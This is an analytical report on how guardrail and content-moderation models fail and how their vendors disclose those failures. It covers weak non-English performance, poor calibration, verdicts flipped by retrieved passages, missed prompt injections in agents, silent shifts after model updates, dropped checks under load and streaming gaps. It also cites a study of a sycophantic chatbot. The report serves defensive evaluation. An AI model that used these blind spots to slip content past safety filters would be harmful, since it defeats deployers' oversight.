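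Other false alarms come from a vendor's broad idea of harm. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024), the technical report on IBM's model, gives examples of what the model should flag. One is a question, asked out of curiosity, about the rules people commonly use for their passwords. Another asks how to use a taser on someone. An IT trainer might well have a legitimate reason to ask the first question, and a new security guard the second.

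IBM presumably wants the model to be cautious, and many of its customers will too. But these examples would give a deployer a much better idea of Granite Guardian's false alarms than the documentation does. The definitions in the documentation are one line long, and "harm" is defined as "content considered generally harmful".

### Languages on the list and off it

A list of supported languages does not reliably predict how well a guardrail will perform in a given language. The guardrail may do poorly in a listed language, or do no worse in an unlisted language than in the listed ones.

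The leaderboard for GuardBench, a benchmark by European Commission researchers, gives F1 scores for over 30,000 prompts in each of five languages. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English. Meta's list of languages for Llama Guard 3, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, includes all five.

| Guardrail | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 90.1 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 86.4 |
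| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 82.5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 |

Granite Guardian, the English-only model, lost 4 to 5 points outside English, and Llama Guard 3 lost 4 to 6. Official language support made no visible difference to the size of the drop, and Granite Guardian did better in every language. Someone choosing a guardrail for German customers based only on the languages each model card lists would have picked Llama Guard 3, the weaker model.

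The likely reason is that a guardrail inherits its ability in other languages from the general model it is built on. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project at IBM, gave this explanation to IBM Research, and *TWGuard* suggests the same for guardrails that handle Mandarin although their cards don't mention it. But this inheritance isn't guaranteed, since MD-Judge, another guardrail on the leaderboard, lost 14 to 20 points outside English.

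GuardBench's four non-English languages are all widely used European ones, so its results don't cover languages such as Tamil or Swahili. Its F1 scores don't distinguish missed harm from false flags, and its leaderboard doesn't include newer models such as Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) covers more languages, in a test that accompanied the release of a new guardrail. The pattern for Llama Guard 3 is almost reversed there. It scored lowest in English (66.9) and highest in Russian (79.2) and Arabic (80.0), neither of which is on Meta's list. The test items probably differ in difficulty between languages, since most of the other guardrails also did unusually well in Korean and rather badly in Chinese. The scores therefore don't establish that Llama Guard 3 understands Arabic better than English.

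That also makes it hard to say which supported languages are weak. Alibaba claims that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. In loose mode, the largest model scored 89.4 in English and 82.7 in Chinese, which was its lowest score even though Alibaba is a Chinese company. This may be a real weakness or just a harder set of Chinese prompts.

Comparisons between guardrails in the same language are more reliable. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in all ten languages listed separately, and its average over all languages was 63.3, compared with 75.2 for Llama Guard 3. Upgrading might therefore have made the guardrail on a multilingual service perform worse.

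NVIDIA discloses that the human-written prompts in Nemotron 3.5's training data were all written in English, and that it translated them with Google Translate. This is more useful than a list. Machine-translated insults are usually tidier than real ones, so a deployer can expect more trouble with slang and with messages that mix two languages. NVIDIA doesn't draw that conclusion, and it publishes one multilingual average per benchmark, ranging from 0.71 to 0.97, instead of a result for each language.

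Tests often rely on machine translation too. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) used Google Translate to translate English datasets into eight other languages. A guardrail trained on machine translations may do better on such a test than on messages from native speakers.

A single entry on the list can also cover a lot of regional variation. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* lists Mandarin as a supported language. According to *TWGuard*, that guardrail and Qwen3Guard were trained on large Mandarin datasets that don't distinguish between regions. A company in Taiwan therefore can't tell from that entry whether the model can recognize local slurs and scams.

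For guardrails that follow a written policy, the policy's language can also affect the results. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai that started with 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers, which native speakers helped evaluate in five languages. The team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into guardrail policies in English and Farsi. In tests, guardrails gave different scores under the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. Pakzad doesn't say how large the differences were, but vendors' language lists generally don't cover the language of the policy.

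The guardrails in that work also approved answers containing claims they had no means of checking, such as that a charity existed. In a session with 35 participants, giving the guardrails web search and other tools changed the verdict in only about 10% of cases.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

Many deployers set thresholds on a guardrail's confidence, so it matters whether that confidence matches how often the guardrail is right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the guardrail's decisions into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct decisions. If a guardrail is 95% confident in its decisions on 100 messages and 80 of those decisions are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of decisions in each.

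In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine downloadable guardrails. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. They note that an error above 10% is usually considered poor. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. Most of the guardrails they examined closely gave the majority of their answers with over 90% confidence, whether or not those answers were correct.

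The error rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of blatantly harmful prompts and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. A deployer therefore can't measure the gap once and apply the same correction to every dataset.

Guardrail models can also be underconfident. On prompts disguised to evade detection, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means it was wrong at most about 13% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the calibration error. The rest must come from WildGuard being less confident than its results justified. A deployer who acted only on very confident flags would have let through attacks that the model had correctly identified.

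Newer guardrails don't seem to have solved this. Lek and colleagues report an error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own model.

Guardrails that reason before answering can have a worse problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such model's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changes what it flags. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. A guardrail that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple adjustment of its scores cut to 1.5%.

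In 2024, Liu and colleagues asked developers to report calibration whenever they release a guardrail. NVIDIA's June 2026 card for Nemotron 3.5 doesn't report it, and neither does IBM's documentation. Calibration is even harder to judge in hosted services. OpenAI calls its category scores the model's confidence, but Liu and colleagues left hosted APIs out of their study because such scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

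Scores can be useful without being calibrated. Padhi and colleagues measured how much harmful content Granite Guardian catches at thresholds that wrongly flag 10%, 1% or 0.1% of harmless items. A deployer can plan with those figures even if a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm, provided its own harmless traffic resembles the harmless items in the test.

### Failures and disclosures side by side

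Rates marked "about" are the estimates derived above. "Absent" means absent from the document named in that row.

| Failure | Measured size | What the vendor's document said | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety misses violations of finance rules | 0% caught | Microsoft's note: detects four kinds of harm, none of them financial | Specific |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) is weaker outside English | F1 4 to 5 points lower in four languages | IBM's documentation for version 3.3: trained and tested only on English | Specific |
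| Nemotron 3.5 flags harmless prompts with alarming words | About 24% flagged | NVIDIA's card: accuracy and F1 of 0.85 on XSTest | Specific, but only after a calculation |
| Granite Guardian (5B) passes disguised violations | 93% passed | IBM's documentation: attacks may cause harmful outputs | Hedge |
| Granite Guardian (3B) flags harmless texts about messaging rules | About 48% flagged | IBM's documentation: nothing on false flags | Absent |
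| Llama Guard 4 flags harmless legal texts | About 67% flagged | Meta's web page: a category for specialised advice, but no error rates | Absent |
| Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 2 on GDPR rules | F1 of 0.06, down from 0.64 | Meta's web page: no error rates | Absent |

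## Do the documents warn of failures outside test conditions?

The documents warn about some failures outside test conditions, most clearly outages and model updates, but they almost never give the size of the effect. Testers usually send one fixed version of a guardrail one short text at a time. In a real product, the guardrail may read a question surrounded by other documents, check the actions of an AI agent, change overnight or fail to answer.

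Some vendors report results from actual use as well as from tests. OpenAI's November 2026 card for its child-abuse image classifier has separate sections for offline evaluation, online evaluation and trials with early partners.

### Documents added to the question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up documents related to a user's question and passes them to the language model with the question. Many chatbots work this way. If the guardrail receives the same combined text, it has to check a question surrounded by those documents.

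*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks, with and without five related passages from English Wikipedia added to each question. The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models are general-purpose, and the researchers gave them Llama Guard's instructions, so their results are only a rough guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built from these models.

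The passages flipped 10.9% of the verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across guardrails. On average, 72% of the flips were for the worse, meaning the guardrail passed a harmful question it had caught before. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts flipping and about 90% of those flips for the worse. Its miss rate rose by a net 19 percentage points or so.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. Irrelevant passages also caused flips. Random Wikipedia text caused fewer than related text in Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4.

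She et al. also tried 1,569 harmless questions, most of which sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts on these questions flipped, but two thirds of the flips corrected a false alarm. The researchers conclude that harmless reference text pushes guardrails towards "safe". This is similar to raising the threshold for flagging, with fewer false flags and more misses. A deployer whose guardrail returns a score could perhaps compensate by lowering the threshold, though the researchers didn't test this.

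Neither of the two other remedies tested helped much. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the flips on harmful questions were for the worse. Making the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies.

The guardrails ranked quite differently on replies than on questions. The researchers collected 54,179 replies from eight language models and showed them to the guardrails with and without the passages. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. Llama Guard 4 was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on replies, while the smaller gpt-oss model, the second steadiest on questions, flipped on 15% of replies. A deployer who needs both input and output checks should test them separately.

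Running the input check before adding the documents is the easiest way to protect it, but then nothing checks the documents. All the passages came from Wikipedia, and a company's own manuals or emails might change the verdicts by a different amount.

Vendors' documents give little warning of failures outside test conditions. AWS tells customers that they can use Bedrock Guardrails with Knowledge Bases, its document retrieval service, but its description of how the guardrails work gives no error rates for that combination. Microsoft comes closest by warning that Azure might be unable to take context into account, but a reader would probably take this to mean that the product needs more context. Meta's web page on Llama Guard 4 doesn't name any conditions that make errors more likely.

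### Agents that use tools

An AI agent can take actions as well as write, for example by calling a payment system. Suppose the hardware shop lets its chatbot issue refunds. The text "Refund order 4417" is harmless, and the refund is wrong only if an earlier step showed that the customer never paid. A guardrail that checks only the latest message can't detect that the refund is wrong.

Newer benchmarks score an agent's whole sequence of tool calls, including risks that emerge only over several steps. Most well-known guardrails were not designed to assess such sequences. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard read a prompt or a response.

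*StepGuard* (2026) reports that content guardrails "generally struggle" on such benchmarks, especially when the verdict depends on tool use and earlier steps. Guardrails trained for agents do better on some tests of whole sequences, but the improvement doesn't reliably carry over to single steps. One of them, AgentDoG, beat the general model it was built on when judging whole sequences but did worse than that model on single steps. Single steps matter because a guardrail has to judge the refund before the agent issues it. The paper also introduces its own guardrail, which had an F1 of about 84% on single steps, so its makers had an interest in showing that the others fall short.

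A guardrail could score well on safety by blocking every refund. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore also measures how often guarded agents still complete harmless tasks.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, while the share of harmless items wrongly blocked was about the same (9% and 10%). The paper's explanation is that categories designed for harmful content only partly match the rules an agent can break.

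That result doesn't contradict Meta's documentation, because prompt injection isn't among Llama Guard 3's categories. Cloudflare, an internet company that runs a guardrail service with Llama Guard 3, says on its *Usage considerations* page that a separate model checks for prompt injection. It also discloses that it doesn't use Llama Guard 3's category for code interpreter abuse, which is the most relevant category for customers whose agents write and run code.

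The vendors of hosted services describe which parts of an agent's work their products cover, but not how well they cover them. OpenAI says in its guide that its moderation API checks what passes between a model and its tools, but gives no error rate for these checks. AWS says that its guardrails work with Bedrock Agents, but reports no results for that use.

OpenAI has been more thorough about chatbot use of gpt-oss-safeguard, even though it advises against that use. It says its report includes safety tests of the models as chatbots because anyone can download them and use them that way. Vendors have an even better reason to publish tests of their guardrails with agents, since they invite customers to use the two together.

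### When the model changes

OpenAI has given developers two different impressions of whether their thresholds will still work after a model update. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a launch post on its developer forum, the company wrote that the new model's scores are "calibrated", meaning they represent the probability that a text violates the policy, and that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with later ones. In its current guide, OpenAI warns that policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

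The guide's warning is safer to follow, because even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen for one model will suit another. Suppose 70 of 100 borderline texts violate the policy. An old model that can't tell them apart scores all 100 at 0.7. A better, new model scores 80 of them at 0.8, of which 64 are violations, and the other 20 at 0.3, of which 6 are violations. Both models are perfectly calibrated on these texts, but at a threshold of 0.75 the old one flags none and the new one flags 80.

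A developer who replied to the launch post listed scores from the old and new models, apparently for the same text. The score for harassment rose from 0.46 to 0.89, and the score for graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. OpenAI's promise applied only to models released after the new one, so these changes don't break it. OpenAI's June 2026 document still describes the model from September 2024, so OpenAI may not have released a model that the promise covers yet.

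AWS customers have less control over updates. AWS writes that updates to Bedrock's guardrail models "apply automatically and require no action on your part", and in the next sentence recommends that customers keep testing. Customers who read only the first sentence could easily miss a change in their error rates. Cloudflare also warns that it may change the underlying model, but it names the current one, so customers can at least look up independent tests of it.

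Shire and Kim (2026) show how much an update can change without the usual quality score showing it in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or the threshold.

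The researchers ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates. In nine tests, most of the updates turned a raw text-prediction model into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these nine tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine tests mostly used models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a deployer would see. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

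The table shows the five updates from one released version of a model to the next.

| Update | False flags, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 3.2 times as many | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
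| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.0 times | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

After the Mistral update, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but its AUC barely changed. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so if an update lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same even though many harmful prompts fall below the threshold.

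None of the commercial products discussed here is known to work this way, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system. A guardrail that reads text doesn't depend on the main model's activations. But any score that doesn't depend on the threshold has the same blind spot. One such score is the area under the precision-recall curve, the only measure OpenAI reports for each category of its moderation model. A future version could match all of those figures and still flag three times as many of a customer's harmless messages.

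To correct the false-positive rate, the researchers ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which required no new labels. In all nine tests where they tried this, the rate returned to within about 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost accuracy, though. After the update with the worst rise in false flags, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

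Deployers of hosted services could do something similar by resending the same harmless messages every week and counting how many are flagged. But a customer who found a problem with Bedrock's content filters could only choose among three filter strengths.

### Outages, overload and long texts

Deployers need to know what happens to a message when a guardrail doesn't respond, and Cloudflare explains this clearly. If a customer has set at least one category to "block" and the evaluator doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request. If the customer has asked only for flags, the request "will proceed without evaluation" so that the service stays available. A customer whose staff review only flagged messages would probably never see the unchecked ones.

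OpenAI lets developers decide what to do when a check fails to run. Its API can return an error in place of the scores, and the guide tells developers to look for an error before reading the scores. AWS's description of how Bedrock Guardrails processes a message covers messages that pass the checks and messages that don't, but not what happens when a check fails to run.

Safety checks may often fail under heavy load. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) summarises load tests from Project Iris, which the AI company Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, published on 30 November 2026. With 64 users at once, the server dropped 18.38% of the safety checks because of the standard way it cleared its memory. With protected memory, it missed none in six hours, but someone would have to know about the problem to fix it.

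Dropped checks cause errors that an accuracy test on the filter itself would not reveal, and the type of error depends on whether the server lets unchecked prompts through. For example, the filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate might receive 10,000 prompts, of which 700 are harmful. If the server drops 18.38% of the checks at random and lets those prompts through, the filter catches about 457 harmful prompts instead of 560, which lowers its actual recall to 65%. If the server blocks every unchecked prompt, about 2,090 harmless prompts are blocked instead of 465.

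Streaming, where users see a reply as the model writes it, can also disable protection. One of Cloudflare's two interfaces checks a streamed reply and logs the result but delivers the reply even if the customer has chosen to block that kind of content. The other holds the reply until the check is complete, so the user no longer gets a stream. OpenAI returns scores for a streamed reply only once the whole text is complete, and in its guide it advises developers to review the scores before showing the text, which also means giving up streaming.

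Both companies disclose these gaps precisely enough for a developer to design around them. This is probably because the gaps follow from how the software works and can be found without measurement.

Documentation of length limits is patchier. Jigsaw, for example, didn't mention Perspective's 501-character limit in its published documentation. Cloudflare splits long texts into pieces and checks each one. Its claim that this "ensures comprehensive moderation" is too strong, because splitting can hide a threat that spans two pieces. Downloadable guardrails have length limits too. She et al. had to leave Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more documents because most of the combined texts were too long for it.

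Long texts can cause errors even when they fit within the model's length limit. To save memory, some servers compress what a language model stores about the earlier part of a conversation. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) found that this compression could make simple keyword monitors less reliable, mainly when the text contained a lot of filler, while leaving strong safety classifiers stable. It recommends testing monitors with the same text lengths and compression settings as the live service.

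### Warnings about deliberate attack

Guardrails give less protection in tests when someone is deliberately trying to get past them. Vendors word their warnings about this very differently.

IBM warns that adversarial attacks on Granite Guardian may lead to unexpected or harmful outputs. A guardrail's output is a verdict on whether content is safe, so a harmful output is presumably one that labels harmful content as safe. The warning would be clearer to many readers if IBM had written that directly.

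AWS says its automatic updates "address new attack vectors". This implies that some attacks work until an update arrives, but the statement reads like a benefit of the service, as does AWS's promise of more consistent protection on the Standard tier.

Cloudflare lists prompt injection among the things it checks for but doesn't say how often the check fails. OpenAI's moderation guide contains no warning about attacks. Of these four vendors, only IBM explicitly tells customers that an attack may succeed, while AWS advises them to keep testing, which is more practical.

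## Do hedged disclaimers help deployers decide?

Hedged disclaimers rarely help deployers decide, because they apply equally well to good and bad products. Even a true statement of a product's limitations helps a deployer only if it could change a decision, such as which product to buy, where to set the threshold or whether to pay people to review content.

### A choice that a hedge can't settle

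Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts a month and loses $5 for each one its filter misses. For $1,500 a month, it can hire reviewers who catch every miss. Whether it should hire them depends on the filter's recall.

| | 90% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per month | 100 | 500 |
| Cost without review | $500 | $2,500 |
| Cost with review | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Cheaper choice | No review | Review |

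"The filter may make errors" is true in both columns, so it can't help the platform choose between them. The options cost the same at 70% recall, when 300 misses cost $1,500. The platform therefore only needs to know whether recall is above or below 70%. Learning that it is 95% rather than 90% wouldn't change the decision.

If the platform thinks that recall is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, it expects to pay $1,500 a month whichever option it picks. If it knew the recall, it would pay $500 in one case and $1,500 in the other, or $1,000 on average. Knowing the recall would therefore save it an average of $500 a month. The hedge saves it nothing because it doesn't help the platform choose between the options.

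A hedge could inform a deployer who thought that filters never fail, but that deployer would learn only that recall is below 100%.

Claims without a number can pass the test. If 400 of the platform's harmful posts are in Polish and the vendor supports only English, misses on those posts alone could cost $2,000, which is more than the price of review. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a vendor telling deployers that it trained its model on explicit hate speech but not on implicit hate speech. A forum where most hate speech is implicit might then choose another product.

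Some advice tells deployers what to do but is incomplete. OpenAI recommended splitting long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters for higher accuracy but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, didn't explain what to do when one chunk is flagged and the next isn't.

### How many model cards state limitations

Many developers state no limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a filled-in section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. Among the top 100 cards, 39% had a limitations section.

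Disclaimers were also more common in the top 100 cards, appearing in 89% of the limitations sections that developers had filled in, compared with 12% overall. Not all of these were hedges. A hospital looking for a clinical diagnostic tool, for example, can rule out a model whose card warns that it is not one.

More recent counts are no more encouraging. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to check 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found some in 12 of them. The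 samples and methods differ too much between studies to show whether documentation has improved since 2022.

For popular models, the main problem is now that safety sections often lack useful detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer had tested the model or how it had failed. Within this group, the amount of safety documentation depended mainly on who had made the model, not on its popularity, so a deployer can't assume that a widely used model has well-documented weaknesses.

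Developers also copy each other's warnings. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from another card. Only 2,672 cards, 0.6% of the total, had a risk section of their own. Copying can be reasonable, since a compressed version of a model probably has most of the original's weaknesses. But further training can change a model's errors, and a copied section won't mention the new ones.

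Even a deployer who wants to compare cards may struggle to find the relevant part. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 cards and found usage information under 97 different headings. The cards often mentioned limitations, but rarely in any depth.

These studies cover AI models in general, not guardrails or moderation APIs specifically. Vendors of those products may do better, since their customers care about safety.

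### What developers do with the documentation

Developers don't always read the sections on risk. Rao and colleagues held design sessions with 16 AI developers, who said they usually focused on the technical parts of a model's documentation and often overlooked the rest.

Some people change their minds when they read about risks. In an experiment by the same team, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for a task such as describing news photos. They then read an account of a real incident and a risk report on each model, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with reports from RiskRAG, a tool the team had built to write more specific risk reports.

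Of the 38 developers, 76% changed their choice after reading the original cards and 82% after reading the RiskRAG reports, a difference of about two people. The specific reports had a clearer effect on reasoning, since the developers who read them named more risks and more ways to reduce them when explaining their choice.

The high rates of changed choices are weak evidence that limitation sections work. Participants had also just read about a serious failure, such as a model labelling a Black couple as gorillas, and no group read about the incident alone. The two models in each pair were of similar quality, so a changed choice wasn't necessarily a better one. The team had picked models whose cards had unusually rich risk sections, so the experiment didn't test hedged disclaimers.

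Liang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of documentation outside the laboratory. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared the models' downloads with those of similar models. In the first of two batches, which ran into Thanksgiving, the new cards made no visible difference. In the second, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. But download counts don't measure whether anyone read the limitations, and a card that helped developers avoid unsuitable models might even reduce downloads.

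### General and specific warnings

Research on computer security offers more direct evidence on the wording of warnings, though mostly from ordinary users rather than businesses. David Modic and Ross Anderson tested warnings about malicious websites. Anderson reported on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that people ignored a general warning that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to one explaining that the page would try to steal their bank details.

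Specific wording doesn't always help, however. *Don't work. Can't work?* (Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 2012) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw a warning when they tried to download a PDF file. All of them noticed it, but 98 downloaded the file anyway. A longer, more specific warning worked no better than a short, general one.

Hedged disclaimers may not help deployers decide, partly because people get used to warnings. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, describe a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning had already weakened the second time they saw it. This effect can carry over from one computer system to another. A developer who has read "may make mistakes" under every chatbot will probably skip the same words in a guardrail's documentation. Ebert et al. also note that companies keep privacy notices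 vague to stay flexible, and write them mainly to show regulators that they comply.

A specific warning can also change people's view of an AI system without changing their behavior. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A label stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" slightly lowered their trust in it, but these users still felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

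General warnings also don't tell people which results to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic puzzles and estimated quantities with advice from an AI system. In some conditions, a permanent disclaimer made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it generally didn't improve their ability to rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

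Telling people where an AI system fails has worked better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this in three tasks. In two of them, people who were told which kinds of items the system got wrong became more accurate. They overrode some of its mistakes and trusted it more on everything else. In the third task, classifying satellite images, accuracy did not improve significantly. A moderator who checks a filter's decisions is in a similar position, and would presumably benefit more from "misses hate without slurs" than from "may be inaccurate".

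A business choosing a guardrail has more time and more options than someone downloading a file. It can adjust its threshold, hire reviewers or buy another product. Specific claims might therefore help deployers more than they helped the people in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested that.

### The case for testing locally

A hedged disclaimer can do some good if it prompts a deployer to test the product on its own traffic. A vendor's figures cannot replace this test, because errors depend on what the deployer's users write and what the deployer's rules forbid. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 4's recall ranged from 22% to 93% depending on the dataset.

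Vendors can publish figures and also recommend local tests, and the figures make the tests more informative. If a deployer measures 60% recall and the vendor has reported 90%, the gap suggests that the deployer's settings are wrong or its traffic is unusual. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Google's disclaimer for leaving users to judge the product's reliability without giving them the tools to do so.

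One reply is that small deployers lack the data, labels and staff for testing. Vendors can also ask a lot of them. Microsoft's guide to handling errors in Azure AI Content Safety tells customers to compare a wrongly judged item with its category definitions, then try other severity thresholds, a blocklist or a category of their own. If the problem remains, Microsoft asks them to send a description of the content, its context, an explanation of the error, the adjustments they tried, and screenshots or logs. A platform that loses $5 per miss would spend more on reporting an error this way than it lost from the error itself.

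Microsoft's procedure also starts when somebody notices an error. Users tend to complain when a filter blocks their posts, but a harmful post in a private group may not upset anyone who would report it. The procedure will therefore find false flags more readily than misses, and it doesn't measure the rate of either.

A rough test takes much less work than this suggests. If 7% of the platform's posts are harmful, its staff would find about 20 harmful posts by reading 290 chosen at random. At 30 seconds per post, that takes about two and a half hours. The platform can then run those 20 posts through the filter and buy human review if the filter catches fewer than 15. If the filter's true recall is either 90% or 50%, this rule gives the wrong answer about 1% to 2% of the time.

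The comparisons that need the most data are those where a mistake costs the least. Distinguishing 75% recall from 65% takes about 220 harmful posts, and so more than 3,000 posts in total, to keep the risk of a wrong answer near 5%. But a wrong choice would cost the platform only $250 a month, because the two options cost almost the same near 70% recall.

Fees are a minor expense for a small test. At the prices Hartmann and colleagues list, running 300 posts of 200 characters each through Google's service would cost about 30 cents. They warn that the cost of access puts large audits out of reach for many researchers, but their own audit was far larger, at five million queries.

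The reply is much stronger for rare harms. If one post in 1,000 encourages self-harm, a deployer would have to read about 50,000 posts to find the 50 examples that Microsoft suggests starting with for each category. That would take over 400 hours. A new platform has no posts to read. Vendors can collect such examples once for all their customers, so their figures are most valuable for the harms that a small deployer can't test.

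A small deployer can also easily choose its examples badly. If it takes its harmful posts from those the filter has already flagged, it will measure a recall of 100%, however many harmful posts the filter misses.

### Can a guardrail create false confidence?

A guardrail can leave a platform worse off if it leads the platform to drop a better safeguard. Without any filter, the platform in the example would lose $5,000 a month to harmful posts, so it would pay $1,500 for human review. If it then installed a free filter with 50% recall and dismissed its reviewers because it overestimated the filter, its monthly cost would rise to $2,500.

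Evidence that deployers behave this way is thin. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some experts expected gpt-oss-safeguard to give businesses a false sense of security. Their main concern was that anyone can download the models, so attackers can study and learn to evade them. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of what businesses believed or did after installing the models.

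Other experts in the same article thought the release was worth the risk. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute said the models were probably useful for small companies that couldn't train their own. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, but that the models could still help against less determined ones. A company that had no filter may well be safer with an imperfect one, provided it keeps its other safeguards.

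Keeping human reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may trust the filter too. Hartmann and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The example assumed that reviewers catch every miss. If seeing that the filter had passed a post led them to catch only half of its misses, review at 50% recall would save $1,250 a month and cost $1,500. The platform would then need to know its reviewers' recall as well as the filter's.

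## Do disclaimers shift liability to deployers?

Disclaimers shift most of the cost of a guardrail's errors from the vendor to the deployer under their contract. They protect the vendor much less against an injured person's claims, and hardly at all against a regulator who thinks the vendor misled its customers.

Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop's chatbot how to clean a stained toilet. The chatbot suggests bleach followed by an acidic descaler, the vendor's guardrail lets the reply through, and the customer is hospitalised after breathing chlorine gas. The shop loses business and wants the vendor to cover its losses. The customer wants compensation from the shop, the vendor or both. If the vendor advertised that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous advice, a regulator may also ask to see the tests behind that claim.

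### What vendors promise in their contracts

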